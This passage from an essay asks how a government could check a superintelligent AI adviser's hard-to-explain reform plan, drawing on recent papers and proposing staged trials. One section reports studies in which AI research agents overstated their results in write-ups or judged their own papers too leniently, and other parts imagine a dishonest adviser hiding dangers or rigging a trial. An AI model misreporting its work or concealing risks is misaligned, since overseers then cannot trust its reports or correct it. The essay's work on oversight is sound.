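Even an adviser with good aims might be hard to instruct. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have made humans serve them. In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms to kill more of them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

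In two other stories, the ants' human servants are safer but less able to help. In the first, the humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where food is, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In the second, the humans may only do things that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

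A government that accepted only the parts of the reform it could follow would be in a similar position. It would reject the microbe, which might be the most valuable part. Asking more questions might not help much. The adviser could truthfully answer every question about harvests, poisons and rivers, but nobody would ask about the plan's most important effect if they had no word for it.

Conitzer considers the reply that a superintelligence might not be so far ahead, because a talented person could perhaps almost reach its level on any one subject after a lifetime of study. He doubts that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence, since humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture will keep extending what people can understand, but he sees no reason to be confident that this will let people understand everything important. McGinn and Deutsch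 disagree about a similar question, and the government must decide what to do before philosophers settle it.

A better reply is that people can often recognise a result without understanding how it came about. Most parents cannot explain how a vaccine works, but they can see that children now rarely catch measles. The officials don't need to understand the microbe to notice hunger, illness or a river full of dead fish.

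The anteater farms show the limits of this reply. The ants needed safety, and the number of dead anteaters was a poor measure of it. If the government asks only for bigger harvests, it may get crops that grow quickly but nourish people poorly. It should also measure nutrition and health, though it can never be sure that its list of measures is complete.

The officials should also question the claim that the reasons cannot be put in human terms, since that claim would be very convenient for a dishonest adviser. Grandmasters learned some ideas from AlphaZero that nobody could state precisely, so the adviser may be able to teach more than it can explain. At the least, it should be able to say which parts of the plan depend on reasons it cannot explain, which in the example is only the microbe.

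### Whether people must understand what they decide

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, begin by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use those answers. But they also argue that science exists partly so that people understand the world, and would do so even if AI systems were more accurate and less biased than human researchers. They use "understanding" to mean that a community can explain its claims, challenge them, and carry on without the AI system.

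They argue that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets people notice and correct failures, and that a society that does not understand what it is doing cannot really decide what to do. The second reason matters most for the government, because if harvests collapse in the twelfth year and the adviser was wrong, somebody else will have to work out what happened to the soil.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish *verified* findings, whose correctness people have checked, from *understood* ones, which people can also explain and challenge. They would let a society use a verified finding while researchers try to understand it. Researchers would start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works.

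This exception would not cover the microbe, because nobody could stop it. Doctors can usually stop a treatment that goes wrong. They can also test a drug on some patients before they give it to others, whereas nobody has verified the reform.

The two also disagree with Bostrom about values, since they want people to choose the goals even if an AI system could predict the choice perfectly. They compare this to an election, where even a machine that could predict the winner with certainty could not replace the vote, because the result has authority only if citizens have deliberated and voted.

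That argument assumes that people decide what matters to them by deliberating. Conitzer points out that a lot depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them, and letting it choose the goal would look more reasonable. But the right thing might then be to fill the universe with lizards and let humanity gradually die out. A government that would refuse to do this wants something other than the moral truth from its adviser, and it should say what that is.

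*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking that people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI systems understand what they are deciding. They must understand the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these, they must show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

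The minister of agriculture could pass much of this test. She could explain the goal, predict roughly what more forest would do to the rivers, and say what would make her give up the new crops. But she would have to list the microbe among the things she does not understand, and admit that this matters because nobody can recall it once it is released. The procedure would stop her from approving the microbe just because the rest of the plan makes sense, though it would not tell her whether the microbe is safe.

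Nobody yet knows whether the procedure improves decisions. Barrett and colleagues worked through two cases, a fictional robot company that wants to use an AI coding agent and the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) proposes that when an important decision depends on an AI system's claims, the system should put them into a form that a machine can check. For example, the adviser might prove that harvests will double if the soil behaves as its model predicts. Park admits that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. In this example, almost all the risk is in the premise about the soil, which a proof checker cannot test.

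### Whether reliability is enough

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that people can rely on a system that nobody understands. He is answering Koskinen (2023), whose *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* discusses the view that scientists who depend on each other need trust, which is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. An opaque AI system does not fit this view, because nobody whom scientists could trust understands everything it has learned. Ortmann's counterexample is the protein program AlphaFold2. He says biologists need to know only that trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and found it reliable.

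Heidari and Mohseni reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. This is a fair point about science, but a weak objection to a government relying on advice it doesn't understand when its people may go hungry. If a thousand countries had released the microbe and 990 of them had prospered, the next country could reasonably release it without waiting for an explanation.

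But Ortmann requires people to have established that the system is reliable in the context where they use it. Researchers could compare AlphaFold's predictions with the shapes that laboratories had measured for many proteins. The officials have no earlier reforms to compare with this one, so they can only point to the adviser's successes with other problems.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* why such successes may not be enough. They imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a test of diagnosis, but she wants to know how well it does on cases like this one. Which cases are like this one depends on the cause of the disease, which she is trying to find out. Likewise, the adviser's success with fertilisers is relevant only if the microbe affects the soil in a similar way, and the officials do not know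 whether it does.

Queloz and Beckmann recommend looking inside the model. They argue that a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some much more reliable than others, so skill at one task is a poorer guide to skill at another than it would be in a person. If researchers could show that the adviser's reliable mechanisms had produced the plan, they would have evidence about the plan itself, and not just about how reliable the adviser is on average. Nobody knows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence.

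So both Ortmann and his critics should reject the microbe for now. To accept it, Ortmann would want successful tests, and Heidari and Mohseni would also want people to work towards an explanation.

### How AI systems report their own work

The adviser would probably report on the reform's progress, but much of that work would have no certificate that a machine could check. Two recent studies of AI research agents suggest that the officials should not rely on the adviser's reports alone.

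*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could tell because it had measured the gains itself, but someone who had only the write-ups would have been misled.

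In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave an AI system the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to judge the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

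The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and did not cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own papers too leniently. A reader who saw only the finished paper might miss such errors of judgment. An earlier system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, had produced a paper that scored high enough in a conference's ordinary peer review to be accepted.

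Two papers are a small sample, researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, and a much more capable adviser might judge its own work better. But MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the evaluators guarded against hindsight by recording their predictions before the system started. The original authors also had an advantage that the officials lack, because they had already worked on the same question and knew what a good answer looked like.

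The studies are also a reason to ask which fields people have tested the adviser in. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. When they gave models Epoch's everyday work and judged the results by the standards they apply to people, the best models scored 65% on average. An adviser could outperform people in every tested field only because nobody had found a way to test it in fields where it might do worse, such as planning a national reform.

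### A theorem about perfect accuracy

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that sounds as if it rules out a trustworthy superintelligence. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

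They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof uses a computer program, G, that asks the adviser whether G will eventually stop. If the adviser answers yes, G runs forever. If it answers no or declines to answer, G stops at once.

1. If the adviser says yes, G runs forever, so the adviser is wrong.
2. If it says no, G stops, so it is wrong again.
3. An accurate adviser must therefore decline to answer, and then G stops.
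4. Anyone who assumes that the adviser is accurate can follow these steps and prove that G stops. She has solved a problem that the adviser cannot.

The argument adapts proofs by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning problems and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

The theorem has very little bearing on the reform. It does not apply to an adviser that gives one wrong answer in a billion, which would be good enough for any government. G, the problem the adviser cannot solve, is about the adviser's own answers, whereas soil behaves the same whatever an adviser says about it. An adviser could fail on G and still be far better than people at everything they care about. Panigrahy and Sharan say that systems could have all three properties under looser definitions that are still useful. Bostrom's principle claims only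 that a superintelligence would probably be right more often than people on most topics.

### Testing the plan in parts

The government cannot try out the whole reform before it decides, but it can test some of it.

The government can start by splitting the plan into steps and moving the irreversible one to the end. The adviser wanted to release the microbe in the third year. If it says the release cannot wait, it should explain what would be lost by waiting. Each step should be worth taking even if the government stops there. Otherwise, farmers might switch to crops that need the microbe before officials decide whether to release it, and refusing would then ruin those farmers.

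Checking a plan's steps one at a time can miss what they do together, just as two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. The adviser might also be the only one who knows how to divide the plan into steps, so a dishonest adviser could divide it in a way that hides the danger.

The officials can also ask the adviser to predict the plan's intermediate results. These predictions are most informative when human experts expect something else. Suppose the adviser predicts that the new crops will cut nitrate pollution in a river by 30% within two years, while the country's agronomists expect no change. If pollution falls by 30%, the officials have good evidence that the adviser understands something the agronomists do not.

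Correct predictions are weak evidence of the adviser's aims, however, because an adviser that wanted to damage the country could predict the pollution just as well. Even if the plan succeeds early on, its effects after 30 years remain uncertain.

A reversible trial could reveal harm that nobody predicted. The government might try the new crops in one valley, and test the microbe on a remote island or in a version that dies out after a few generations. This can be worth a long delay. Suppose a good microbe would bring benefits of $1 billion a year for 50 years, a bad one would cost $10 billion a year for as long, and the officials are 95% sure that it is good. Here is what they can expect on average over the 50 years:

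| Decision | Average result |
|---|---|
| Release it now | +$22.5 billion |
| Release it after a five-year trial that cannot detect a bad microbe | +$20.3 billion |
| Run a five-year trial that detects a bad microbe 80% of the time, and release it if nothing goes wrong | +$38.3 billion |

The table leaves out the cost of the trial and assumes that a good microbe always passes. On these figures, releasing the microbe now is better than never releasing it, but waiting for the trial is better still. The trial is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of detecting a bad microbe.

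A small trial can still mislead. Scientists promoted the cane toad as a way to control pests in sugar cane because it seemed to have worked in Puerto Rico. Queensland released it in 1935, but it failed to control the local beetles and is still spreading across northern Australia. A microbe that dies out may also behave differently from one that does not, and some harm may take longer than five years to appear. Danaher points out that people can tell that an AI system is benefiting them now, but this doesn't show that it will benefit them in the long run. An adviser with bad aims could also make sure that the trial went well.

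Finally, the government could describe the problem to an AI system from another company without mentioning the first plan. If the second system also proposed releasing a microbe that worked in the same way, that would be strong evidence that the biology is sound. Officials could also show the second system the plan and ask it to find faults. Human experts might be able to check a specific objection, as they could with Masullo's draft proof.

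A second adviser is less helpful if both might have the same bad aims. Suppose each has a 5% chance of having them. If the risks are independent, the chance that both have them is 0.25%. But if most of the risk comes from a training method that both companies use, the chance could be about 4%. The second adviser might also say that it cannot explain its reasons in human terms. If the two then disagreed, the officials would have no arguments to compare, though they could still treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

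With these tests, the government can reasonably begin with the new crops and some of the forest, and keep the microbe on its island. It might have to decide sooner if people would starve during the trial. In the example, waiting would stop being worthwhile if each year of delay cost more than about $3 billion on top of the lost benefits. Heidari and Mohseni allow researchers to put off understanding a result in an emergency if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the public knows about it, and researchers give priority to understanding the result later. The government could adopt the same conditions so that the adviser is not the only one to decide that there is an emergency, though they would not make the microbe any safer.
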